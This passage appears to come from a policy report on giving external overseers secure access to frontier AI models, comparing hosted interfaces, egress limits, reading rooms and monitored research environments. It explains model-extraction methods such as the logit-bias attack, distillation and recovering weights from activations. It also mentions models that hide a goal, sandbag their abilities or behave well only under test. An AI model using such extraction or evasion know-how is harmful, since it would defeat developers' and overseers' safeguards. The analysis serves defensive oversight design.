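Researchers also have less practice with large models than their tools allow. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed interpretability papers and found that 61% of those since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much better open models were available. A frontier developer that opened such an interface might find that few overseers had used the methods on a comparable model.

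NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters to work with, so that one person's changes don't affect anyone else's experiment. This protects the shared model from tampering, but it wouldn't protect secret weights from a user who asked to save them. A closed developer would have to block such requests and accept that every user learns the model's architecture, since writing an experiment on a layer requires knowing that the layer exists and how wide it is.

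In 2024, Bau proposed protecting closed models by limiting outgoing data. He reasoned that users can do their legitimate work with very small downloads, so the service could set the limit low enough that copying a large model would take many months or years, even using all users' combined bandwidth. The plan was untested, and the compression methods described earlier could cut a year of copying to between four and 23 days.

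### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) includes a table, the Access–Risk Matrix, that rates what could go wrong with each type of access. Hurel and colleagues developed it in three workshops between October and December 2025, then asked the participants and other specialists to review drafts. The ratings describe how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access, "medium" means that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly.

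| Risk | Query | Read internals | Change internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
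| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access, the right to change a model's internals, carries the most risk overall. That is reasonable across everything an attacker might do, but it could mislead a developer worried mainly about theft, since Hurel and colleagues rate read access as the greater theft risk.

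The categories are also too broad for deciding what to grant. Read access covers both activations and weights, so an overseer who can read the activations of one layer falls into the same category as one who can read every parameter. The "high" rating for theft refers mainly to copying the weights directly. Write access ranges from altering activations during a single run, which does not change the model permanently, to removing a model's safety controls. Tampering is most dangerous when the change persists and affects later users. If overseers fine-tune a separate copy that the host deletes after the review, this avoids most of that danger, although someone could still misuse the copy before then.

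Hurel and colleagues give a medium rating to access that outlasts its permission but can only send questions to the model. They give no rating to lingering access that can read the weights, though such access is surely worse, and the omission is hard to explain.

Google funded the study and is one of the companies that would have to grant this access, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops. This gives some reason to suspect that the ratings exaggerate the risks. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want developers to give evaluators adequate access, which isn't an obviously convenient conclusion for Google. The bigger weakness is the evidence, since they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that outsiders find it difficult to tell which.

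The matrix also leaves out government regulators and law enforcement. Its ratings may still apply to them, since a stolen login does the same damage whoever owned it. The recommended safeguards are less suitable for these bodies because they assume that access rests on a contract or memorandum of understanding. They include clauses against competing with the developer and requirements to destroy data afterwards. A regulator with a legal right to inspect a model may have no reason to sign such a contract, and the safety authority of a joint laboratory might write the rules itself.

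### How token probabilities revealed a layer

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. They used only features that OpenAI offered to its customers.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of activations, h, into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Suppose h has d entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Each answer comes with 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only d independent ways because they are all computed from the d numbers in h. Once someone has collected the scores for d prompts, each new list of scores is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists therefore gives d, which was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. The lists also reveal W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

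OpenAI's interface showed probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. The researchers got around this with logit bias, a separate feature that lets a customer raise the score of a chosen token. By raising different tokens in turn, they could see probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Two features that each looked fairly harmless revealed much more when combined.

The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main products, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. After they warned the affected companies, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

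The last layer alone is not enough to run a model. In a model with a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 10,000, that layer would contain a billion parameters, or 0.1% of the total. The method also doesn't extend easily to deeper layers, because the calculations between them are not simple multiplications.

For overseers, the combination of access rights that made the 2024 attack cheap matters more than the small amount the researchers recovered. The grey-box level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes both token probabilities and control over how the model picks words, so it could restore that combination, depending on the details. A developer could avoid this by returning probabilities only for the answers that a test compares, such as "yes" and "no".

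### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can only query a model can still copy some of its skills without obtaining its weights. They can do this through distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

Frontier model developers say competitors already distill their models on a large scale. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary customers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that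 White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also describe a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from, and allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

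Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released these in August and September 2025. The agencies also call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, which is much harder to establish than that they collected a lot of data. The claim that so many tokens left through ordinary accounts is more plausible, since several developers had reported it separately.

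An overseer's transcripts could be better training material than a customer's, because overseers may see the model's full written reasoning and may test it before release. Egress limits do little to protect these transcripts. At the earlier limit of 50 megabytes a day, an overseer could send out about 170 million words, or 220 million tokens, in 20 business days. That is less than the billions in the American warning, but it could still be useful to a competitor. The same allowance would cover only a thousandth of the uncompressed weights of a trillion-parameter model.

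Defences against distillation could also spoil an overseer's tests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An evaluator with a new account and 20 days to run thousands of automated tests would look very suspicious by this standard. If the developer's systems then changed the model's answers, the evaluator could reach the wrong conclusion without realising the answers had been altered. An access agreement should therefore exempt overseers' accounts from altered answers.

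### Working out weights from activations and gradients

Charnock and colleagues' warning that activations and gradients could expose weights follows from fairly simple mathematics. Much of a language model consists of matrices of weights. Each one takes a list of activations x and produces another list:

y = W × x

Suppose a user can set x and read y. If the user sets the first entry of x to one and all the others to zero, y is the first column of W. Repeating this for each of x's 10,000 entries gives the whole matrix.

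A user who can only read activations needs a little more work. They record x and y for 10,000 sufficiently varied inputs, put these side by side as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and calculate

W = Y × X⁻¹

Returning only averages wouldn't prevent this, because the average of y is still W times the average of x. Gradients also reveal W, since the gradient of the first entry of y with respect to x is the first row of W. Rounding errors would make these results approximate, but a model usually still works with small errors in its weights.

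A hosted interface that blocks downloads could still leak the weights through permitted requests, but a thief would have to extract about as many numbers as there are weights or compress the weights first. A trillion-parameter model has as many weights as 10,000 matrices of 10,000 by 10,000, each with 100 million entries. A limit on outgoing data therefore matters as much for an interface that returns activations as for one that holds files. Preventing users from running arbitrary code also helps, because it makes it harder to compress the weights on the server.

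Charnock and colleagues found no external evaluator with white-box access to a closed frontier model as of January 2026, so people outside the developers have had little chance to try this attack on one. Developers should still assume it works. It's less clear how much a thief could do with a limited set of activations, for instance by training a new layer to imitate an old one.

A host can make the simple version much harder by letting users read activations only at the boundaries between whole layers. Several matrices and some non-linear steps then lie between any two readings, so users can't solve for the weights by inverting a matrix.

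### A two-week grant to look for a hidden goal

Least privilege means giving each person only the rights their task requires, and only for as long as they need them. Suppose an overseer has to check whether a new model is pursuing a hidden goal. The model has a trillion parameters in 100 layers, each 10,000 activations wide.

The developer grants the following rights:

- queries to one fixed version of the model, without filters and with control over the raw text that enters it
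- activations at the boundaries between layers
- a set list of calculations that the overseer can run on those activations on the server
- five megabytes a day of outgoing data
- a login that expires after ten working days

The overseer could begin with one set of prompts in which the model plays an honest character and another in which it plays a deceptive one. The server averages the activations for each set and returns the difference, which takes up two megabytes for all 100 layers. The overseer then runs 100,000 varied prompts, has the server score each reply using this difference as a probe, and downloads the scores, which take up less than half a megabyte. Finally, the overseer downloads the 500 highest-scoring transcripts to read, which come to about six megabytes if they average 2,000 words.

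The whole search needs less than nine megabytes of the 50-megabyte allowance. Somebody who stole the login and used the entire allowance for weights would get half of one matrix, or 0.005% of the model. Even if they could compress the model to 20 gigabytes, the smallest size considered earlier, they would get 0.25% of it.

The overseer gives up quite a lot in return.

| Withheld | What it costs the search |
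|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The overseer has to repeat prompts to find rare answers: about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing one that the model gives 1% of the time |
| Altering activations | The overseer can't check whether a pattern causes the behaviour, or whether the model behaves well only because it suspects a test |
| Gradients | The search for a hidden trigger relies on guesswork |
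| Fine-tuning | The overseer can't bring out abilities that the model may be hiding to serve its goal |
| Activations inside layers | The overseer can't trace the circuit behind a suspicious pattern |
| Arbitrary code | New kinds of test have to wait until the host adds the calculations they need |
| Download | The overseer can't repeat the work later unless the host keeps the same version |
| Other versions | The overseer can't tell which stage of training produced the goal, and the result may not hold after an update |
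| More time | Ten working days is half the shortest period that Charnock and colleagues recommend for any access level |

The most serious loss is probably the right to alter activations. An overseer might find an activation pattern that appears whenever the model gives biased advice about its developer's competitors. The pattern could be causing the bias, or it could just represent the competitors' names. Suppressing it and rerunning the prompts would help show which. An overseer who can't alter activations can report only that the pattern and the bias occur together, which the developer can dismiss as a coincidence.

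Withholding arbitrary code also makes it harder for the overseer to train its own sparse autoencoder. Training one on a billion tokens from one layer would require about 20 terabytes of activations, which the overseer could never export under this limit. The host would have to offer the training as one of its approved calculations, or the overseer would have to use an autoencoder made by the developer, whose choice of training text could affect what the autoencoder detects.

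Withholding the download hinders the overseer little during the two weeks, because the overseer can run every planned test on the server. It becomes a problem if the developer later disputes the result. An agreement to keep that version unchanged for, say, a year would solve most of this problem without creating another copy elsewhere.

A search that finds nothing wouldn't rule out a serious hidden fault. If the fault rate and search accuracy were the same as in the earlier example of a flawed detection tool, a clean result would lower the chance of such a fault from 5% to about 2.7%. That reduction is useful, but it would be hard to justify releasing a very dangerous model on the strength of a clean result alone.

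The developer could grant further rights in stages to restore some of what the overseer lost. If the probe finds a suspicious pattern, the overseer could get three days to alter activations at the relevant layers, and then perhaps a short period to fine-tune a separate copy. Most reviews would never reach these stages, so few people would hold the riskier rights at any one time. The two sides should agree in advance on what evidence unlocks each stage. Otherwise the developer could stop an investigation just as the overseer began to find something.

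## Secure reading rooms

The right to run arbitrary code gives an overseer the most freedom to investigate a hosted model, but it is the most dangerous right to grant over a network. A reading room is one way to grant it in person. The overseer travels to a guarded room, has full use of the weights there, and leaves without them.

In response to the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that auditors work in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the sealed rooms that intelligence agencies use for secret material. They expected developers to react to leaks by limiting auditors to querying the model, which they thought would make audits too shallow, but they also accepted that auditors given the weights might leak them.

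Hosted systems such as NDIF reduce the need for a secure reading room because they let outsiders use gradients and change activations without holding the weights. A room is still useful for experiments that don't fit a fixed list of permitted operations.

### A visit from entry to exit

A laboratory could copy most of the procedure from sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) and older reading rooms. The overseer first applies to the room's custodian, who checks the overseer's identity and recent employers and explains the rules. When the overseer arrives, a guard records the time and takes their phone, watch, laptop and bag. The walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices.

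Someone with a phone could copy the weights by running a program that displays them on the terminal as a stream of square barcodes, each holding about three kilobytes, and filming the screen. At ten barcodes a second, copying a model compressed to 20 gigabytes would take about 190 hours, or 24 working days. Copying the same amount of data by hand, at 20 words a minute for eight hours a day, would take about 350,000 days.

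In a secure reading room, the overseer sits at a terminal with a screen, a keyboard and no usable ports. A cable links the terminal to a guarded computing cluster that holds the weights, and the overseer's login works only there. The overseer can run any program and fine-tune a temporary copy of the model, but can't send anything out. A supervisor stays in the room and reads any handwritten notes before the overseer leaves.

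Test scores, charts and transcripts go out separately. The overseer marks the files to release, and a reviewer checks that they contain no weights and reveal no more about the developer's methods than the finding requires. The custodian, not the developer, should decide what to release, after giving the developer a fixed time to object. Finally, the guard searches the overseer and returns the phone.

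### The computers behind the room

A room for reading documents needs only a table or an offline computer. Overseers can learn little by looking at a model's trillion weights, so they have to run the model. If running it took three terabytes of memory, in line with Bau's estimate, the room would need 15 graphics processors with 200 gigabytes each. Fine-tuning the whole model would take several times as many.

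The location of the cluster determines whether the room adds another copy of the weights. A room at the developer's own data centre can use machines that already hold them. Volkov and colleagues suggest that auditors could also use existing SCIFs, such as those at universities. But a university room would need either its own cluster, which would hold another copy, or a dedicated line to the developer's cluster. The line would be safer if it carried only keystrokes and screen images, but attackers could still probe it.

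### Source code in American patent cases

When one company sues another over a software patent, its experts may need to read the other side's source code. The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, a template from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out rules for this. The owner puts the code on a secured computer without internet access, in a secured room. Reviewers may not copy code onto any device, but can request printouts of limited portions for court papers. The owner may watch them, but only to check that nobody records or copies the code.

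The template also offers a good model for vetting overseers. A party that wants to use an expert must list everyone who has paid that expert for relevant work in the past five years, and the owner has 14 days to object. If they can't agree, the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need. Under a similar rule, a developer that wanted to exclude an inconvenient overseer would have to convince a neutral decision-maker.

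The US District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* separates the code's owner from the room more strictly. An independent escrow agent hosts the computer, and only two lawyers and two experts from the other side may use it. Nobody from the owner's side may use it again until the parties finish gathering evidence. A similar rule for AI laboratories could stop the developer from watching overseers' tests, but an independent host with its own cluster would need a copy of the weights.

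Courts also limit how much printed source code can leave the room, much as an egress limit would. In a case against Facebook, the judge set an initial limit of 250 printed pages, with no more than 25 in a row, according to Winston & Strawn's *Judge Albright Rules on Disputed Source Code Protocol*.

Judges have trusted these arrangements even when a foreign state owned one of the companies involved. Nixon Peabody's *Managing source code discovery in patent and high tech intellectual property litigation* (2025) describes how an appeals court let lawyers for a Chinese state-owned chipmaker inspect code from its American rival Micron. The court considered the protective order sufficient, partly because the chipmaker's employees could not see the code.

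The rules have still failed in practice, and supervision gives little protection if the supervisor doesn't read the reviewer's notes. In a case between the security companies Finjan and ESET, a lawyer for Finjan typed about 40 pages of ESET's directory structure (the names and arrangement of its code folders) onto his laptop in the review room. ESET's side knew he had the laptop but assumed he was using it properly, and objected only after he showed the list to a witness. In its *Order Regarding Protective Order Violations*, the court found that he had broken the rules, but that his conduct didn't justify the level of sanctions ESET wanted.

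Material is even harder to protect once it leaves the room. IP/DE (2021), a blog about intellectual property cases in Delaware, describes lawyers who kept an apparently unencrypted copy of the other side's code on their network for almost a year. They kept no log of copies and sent the code to a contractor who had not signed the protective order. The court imposed sanctions, but these could not undo the exposure.

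### The EU–US trade talks

The European Union and the United States kept the draft texts of their proposed trade deal, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), secret. After the German news organisation Correctiv published about 100 documents in summer 2015, legislators lost online access and had to travel to a reading room in Brussels, according to Mongabay's *Leaked docs reveal TTIP unfriendly environment consumers democracy* (2016).

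National governments then opened their own rooms, under the rules in the Council of the European Union's *Improving access of Member States to certain classified documents* (2015). A security officer stayed with visitors throughout. Visitors left their phones in lockers, signed a logbook, and read the texts on watermarked paper or on computers with no network, printer or working USB port. They could take handwritten notes home if the notes didn't amount to a copy.

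Correctiv's *35 square meters of transparency* (2016) describes the TTIP reading room in Berlin, which had eight seats and opened for two hours twice a day. If it opened five days a week, giving each of Germany's roughly 630 members of parliament one visit would have taken about eight weeks. In *Read this German MP's account of the TTIP reading room*, a member recalls having two hours to read about 300 pages, or 24 seconds a page. Members also could not quote the texts in parliament or discuss them in public. Overseers could not work under such a rule because they have to report what they find.

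The texts leaked anyway. On 1 May 2016, three months after the Berlin room opened, Greenpeace Netherlands announced that it had 248 pages, more than two-thirds of the draft, according to Greenpeace's *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws* (2016). Greenpeace retyped the copies before publication because they had been marked to make them traceable, according to Common Dreams (2016). There is no public evidence that the leak came from a reading room, and negotiators also had the texts, so the leak is weak evidence of how well the rooms worked.

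The leaked pages probably held around 100,000 words, or 0.6 megabytes. A model compressed to 20 gigabytes is more than 30,000 times larger, too large for anyone to retype. A reading room therefore protects weights much better than it protected trade texts. It may not protect a developer's methods as well, because they may be short enough to write on one sheet of paper.

The United States also reserved the right to withdraw its texts from every national room after a single leak. This gave governments a reason to police their visitors. In a joint AI laboratory with the same rule, one careless inspector or one false accusation could end oversight for every member state.

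### Huawei's code in Banbury

Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) is a closer precedent, because it oversaw one company for years. It opened in 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to inspect equipment that the Chinese company sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*.

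The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year. Staff could do the core work only inside the secure building, so pandemic lockdowns cut the time they had for it. They also depended on Huawei for equipment. Auditors found that Huawei had filled six of nine hardware requests late, although the board judged that this did no harm. The board was more concerned that a contractual matter had limited the government's freedom to choose which products to inspect.

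The board's 2019 report identified "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not blame interference by the Chinese state, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). Two years later, the board reported that Huawei had fixed specific faults but that its general software quality had not improved during 2020. A permanent, cleared team working in a closed building can evidently find serious defects, but it may not be able to make the company improve its engineering.

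### Is the inspected version the one in use?

The Banbury staff struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, which a program translates into the binary code that equipment runs. Translating the same source twice can give different binaries, for instance if the tools or settings have changed. Even an honest company may therefore be unable to prove a match, which makes it hard for inspectors to detect a dishonest company that shows them a clean version.

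Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* reports that the centre studied four products in depth and could not reproduce their builds. ITPro's *UK gov* reported that in 2019 the board could still give only "limited assurance" about Huawei's products. During 2020, the centre's tenth year, Huawei supplied eight builds that met the government's standard and promised to meet it for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain.

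Checking that the inspected model matches the deployed one should be easier than the same check for ordinary software, because weights are not compiled from source code. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint. An overseer could record the weights' fingerprint in the reading room and compare it with one from the servers that customers use.

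Developers often store weights in fewer bytes and split them across machines before putting a model into service, which changes the fingerprint. Overseers would need to repeat this conversion in the room and fingerprint the result, much as the Banbury staff tried to rebuild Huawei's software. The public service also includes standing instructions, filters and sometimes several models, any of which can change its behaviour. Delaware's rules require the owner to list the name, location and fingerprint of every file on the review computer, and a developer could provide a similar list for a whole AI system. The list should use a newer hash function than MD5, which Delaware uses, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint.

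Overseers or the custodian should also take the fingerprint on the public servers themselves, because if the developer does it alone, overseers have to trust the developer's result. Overseers could also send the same prompts to the inspected and public versions and compare the answers. If the versions differed on one prompt in 1,000, about 3,000 random prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing a difference. Overseers should send these prompts from ordinary customer accounts, since the developer could direct a known overseer's account to the inspected version. Even then, random prompts would probably miss a change that appears only after a secret phrase.

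Models also change often. A fingerprint would show that an update had replaced the inspected version, but not whether the change was important enough for another inspection.

### What still leaves the room

A reading room mainly protects against bulk copying and the theft of logins from a distance.

| Route | Overseer with a remote login | Overseer in a reading room |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk copying over the network | Possible within the egress limit | Blocked, unless someone breaks into the cluster |
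| Stolen password | May work from anywhere | Works only at a guarded terminal |
| Phone or storage drive | The overseer can film the screen at home | A search should catch it, unless the guard helps |
| Memory and conversation | Remains | Remains |
| The cluster's own administrators | Remain | Remain |

A bribed guard could let someone bring in a phone or take out a drive, but stealing the weights would usually also require someone at the terminal. Suppose an overseer can't remove the weights without a guard's help and, as guessed earlier, has a one-in-twenty chance of recruiting an accomplice. Ten overseers would then add about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, instead of 0.99. The calculation leaves out attacks on the cluster itself.

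The room does much less to protect the developer's methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July, consider how a rival could obtain the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are specific to insights:

- drawing information out of people in conversation
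- learning it from former employees
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- poisoning training data so that a model later reveals secrets

Most of these methods work because an insight can be very small. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even a breakthrough as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The hidden recorder at OpenAI could have picked up such a conversation.

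An overseer with a good memory could memorize valuable methods and leave without taking any weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, getting methods a year ahead of its own would help a rival as much as almost tripling its computing power. The methods would also help with its next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one. But a thief who takes only the methods still needs chips, data and engineers to use them, so stolen weights are more useful to a criminal group.

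RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation, where few people know more than their own part of the work. Oversight can conflict with this, because an overseer may need to study a model's architecture, training data and internal test results together. ESET told the court that no single employee, not even its chief technology officer, had access to all its source code, so a lawyer in the review room may have seen more of it than anyone at the company.

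It's also hard to prove that somebody used what they remember. In *Bradford Technologies, Inc. v. NCV et al*, the defendants claimed that the head of the company suing them had reviewed their source code and then used it to upgrade his product. His side denied this, and the court had to order a separate search for evidence.

The California template is meant to reduce this danger by limiting people's later work. Anyone who has seen the most confidential material may not work on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. A developer could ask overseers not to build models for a competitor for two years. This restriction should not cover evaluating competitors' models, because evaluators need to work for several companies. Developers can also show overseers less, for example by leaving training methods out of a review that doesn't need them.

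### What the room costs oversight

Volkov and colleagues expect SCIFs to be cost-effective but leave the cost analysis to later work. They don't know whether the inconvenience of working in one would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, or by a factor of two or ten. If it halved productivity, an auditor would get ten days' work done in a review of 20 business days. If it cut productivity by a factor of ten, the auditor would get two days' work done, which would be little better than having no access.

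*Source Code Protective Orders, from the perspective of a source-code examiner* (Schulman, 2019) draws on about 20 years of work in review rooms. Typical rules limit examiners to office hours, handwritten notes and a set of tools that lawyers agreed on in advance, often without asking an expert. Because the room has no internet, an examiner who wants to look up a long function name may have to write it down, walk down the hall and type it in. Schulman suspects that some companies want these restrictions partly to make the examination slow and expensive. An AI developer facing an unwelcome inspection could have the same motive.

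Some of the problems would be worse for AI. Overseers use research software that changes constantly, and the custodian would have to check each new tool before anyone brought it into the room. Schulman also describes cases where the two sides' code was kept in different cities, so examiners could hardly compare it. An evaluator who wanted to check whether one company's model imitated another's would need both models in the same room, which neither company is likely to accept.

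Reviewing outgoing files can also reveal what overseers suspect. In patent cases, the owner usually sees which pages an examiner wants to print, so the examiner has a reason to delay printing until the last minute. A developer that saw which transcripts an overseer chose to export could guess what the next test would cover.

Travel and queues also take time. If ten member states each sent three inspectors to a room with eight seats, each inspector would get a seat about one day in four. Repeating an experiment would mean booking another visit, and a second team checking the result would have to join the same queue. Long calculations could run overnight, but an inspector who made a mistake in the first line of code would not find out until the next morning.

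Secure reading rooms also make collaboration harder. An overseer who finds a puzzling pattern in the activations can't show it to a colleague elsewhere, which is a serious loss because the specialist who could interpret it may be in another country. According to Finnegan (2024), American courts sometimes order a company to move its code when review would otherwise be extremely inefficient or unduly expensive. An access agreement could give overseers a similar right of appeal.

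For most reviews, these burdens are hard to justify when overseers could run a fixed set of experiments remotely in a workspace that logs their actions. A reading room makes more sense for experiments that need arbitrary code, and for models whose theft would be exceptionally dangerous. It also suits a joint laboratory's own safety staff, who might work nearby, better than an outside evaluator who has to visit a different room for each client.

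## Monitored research environments

A monitored research environment is a remote workspace where the host logs what users do and checks their results before releasing them. Health researchers call this a trusted research environment (TRE) and use it to study medical records without downloading them. An overseer could study a model in one without travelling to a reading room. But somebody has to read the logs, and if the developer does, it can work out what the overseer suspects.

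### From login to release

The host first checks who is logging in. A physical security key would stop someone who has stolen only a password, but it wouldn't stop an authorised user from logging in and letting a colleague take over. UK Biobank, a British charity with health data on half a million volunteers, discovered in April 2026 that sellers were offering some of its data on a Chinese online marketplace. In two of the three cases, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account.

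The overseer works on a virtual desktop. Programs run on the host's machines, and the overseer's own computer receives only a picture of the screen. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends cutting this workspace off from the internet and disabling the clipboard, external drives and screen capture. These measures stop ordinary copying, although an overseer at home can still film the screen with a phone. A configuration error can also break the workspace's isolation, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that this could expose one team's data to another when several projects share a system.

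Most researchers want a general programming language such as Python. If a host approves Python without further limits, they can run arbitrary code, including code that compresses weights or attacks other machines, even if the host's list of approved tools excludes software made for those purposes.

The activity log records each login, command and file. It doesn't block anything, but it can deter people and help investigators. To make secret edits detectable, the host can link the entries with a hash function, the same kind of fingerprint that overseers can use to compare weights:

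fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Changing one log entry then changes every later fingerprint. If the host sends the latest fingerprint to both the overseer and the developer each day, it can't alter an earlier day's entries without their noticing. Tlaie and Farrell suggest a blockchain for this purpose, which seems more elaborate than three parties need. Neither method can reveal an action that the host never recorded. Gomez and colleagues add that the log should not capture passwords, since anyone who stole the log could use them to log in as an overseer.

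Alerts point security staff to unusual activity while they can still act. If ten overseers each carry out 1,000 actions a day and an alert rule wrongly flags one action in 1,000, staff would get ten false alarms a day and might soon stop examining them closely. A patient thief who behaves like an ordinary user might not trigger an alert at all.

Finally, a person or program reviews each result before it leaves the workspace. This step matters most when an authorised user labels secret data as a finding, because that user has already passed the identity check and may have done nothing unusual inside the workspace.

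### The Five Safes

Hosts of medical and statistical data often choose their protections using the Five Safes, a framework that *The Data Tags Suite (DATS) model* credits to Ritchie. The framework consists of five questions about any request for access. The last column of the table shows how they apply to model weights.

| Question | For medical records | For a model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people? | Researchers complete training and sign a legal agreement | Overseers pass vetting |
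| Safe projects? | A panel approves the purpose and design of the study | The two sides agree on the scope of the review, which may tell the developer what the overseer suspects |
| Safe settings? | An isolated system blocks unauthorised copying | The same |
| Safe data? | The host removes names and other identifying details | The host can limit which layers or values overseers read |
| Safe outputs? | A reviewer looks for details about individuals | A reviewer looks for pieces of the weights and secret methods |

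Removing names from medical records protects patients and still lets a researcher study heart disease, but model weights have no equivalent step. A model stripped of whatever makes it valuable would no longer be the model the overseer needs to test. A laboratory therefore has to rely more heavily on the other four answers.

### UK Biobank's missing check

Until 2024, approved researchers could download most of UK Biobank's data to their own computers. UK Biobank then required nearly all of them to work on its platform and marked its own files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether a file of "results" was really a list of participants. UK Biobank believes the people behind the three listings modified the data and exported them as results.

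The weakness was visible beforehand. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the platform seemed to run without output checking and that nobody had independently assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank was already buying an automated checking system but hadn't installed it.

An anonymous researcher reported the breach by email on 14 April, after UK Biobank's own monitoring had failed to detect it. UK Biobank later obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 from the company that runs the platform, but warned that they might be incomplete and would take time to review. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that technical safeguards such as logs must come with institutional accountability for what happens to the data, and that oversight must continue after a host has granted access.

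UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, which contained no names or addresses. Its account relies heavily on explanations from the hospitals involved, which it couldn't verify independently.

The breach also stopped other people's research. UK Biobank initially planned daily monitoring and a strict limit on the size of exported files, according to its *A message to our participants*. It then closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, ended running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* set out a phased reopening from September, with no downloads of results at first, limited manual checks later in 2026 and automated checks by early 2027. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months. If a laboratory reacted to a leak in the same way, oversight could stop just before a model's release.

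A reviewer checking outputs can miss disguised data, so the Oversight Committee was too confident when it wrote that a repeat "should no longer be possible" once output checking is in place. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* more cautiously describes such environments as reducing the risk of disclosure without eliminating it.

### Research on records that nobody browses

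OpenSAFELY, a British platform built during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives researchers much less freedom. It covers the family doctors' records of more than 99% of people in England, but ordinary users never see an individual record. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platform works.

1. The researcher defines the patients and variables to study in a special query language.
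2. The platform generates dummy data with the same structure as the real dataset but no information about real patients.
3. The researcher writes and tests the analysis on the dummy data, outside the secure system.
4. The platform runs the finished code on the real records and logs it publicly.
5. The researcher views tables and charts inside the secure system, and asks to release some of them.
6. A person checks these for details about individuals before releasing them.

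By January 2024, researchers at 11 organisations had used OpenSAFELY to complete 59 papers, so it supports useful work, but the count doesn't measure how much research the restrictions prevented. Nab and colleagues acknowledge that solving problems and developing code may take longer when researchers can't look at the data. Dummy data also don't reproduce the real relationships between variables, so researchers can't use them to judge whether a study is feasible.

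Research in other secure settings has been slow. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* describes a project whose researchers chose a dataset partly because they expected quick access. They used it over 442 days and had to do all their analysis in one building in Edinburgh, and several problems lengthened the work. This is one team's experience, and not all of the 442 days were delay.

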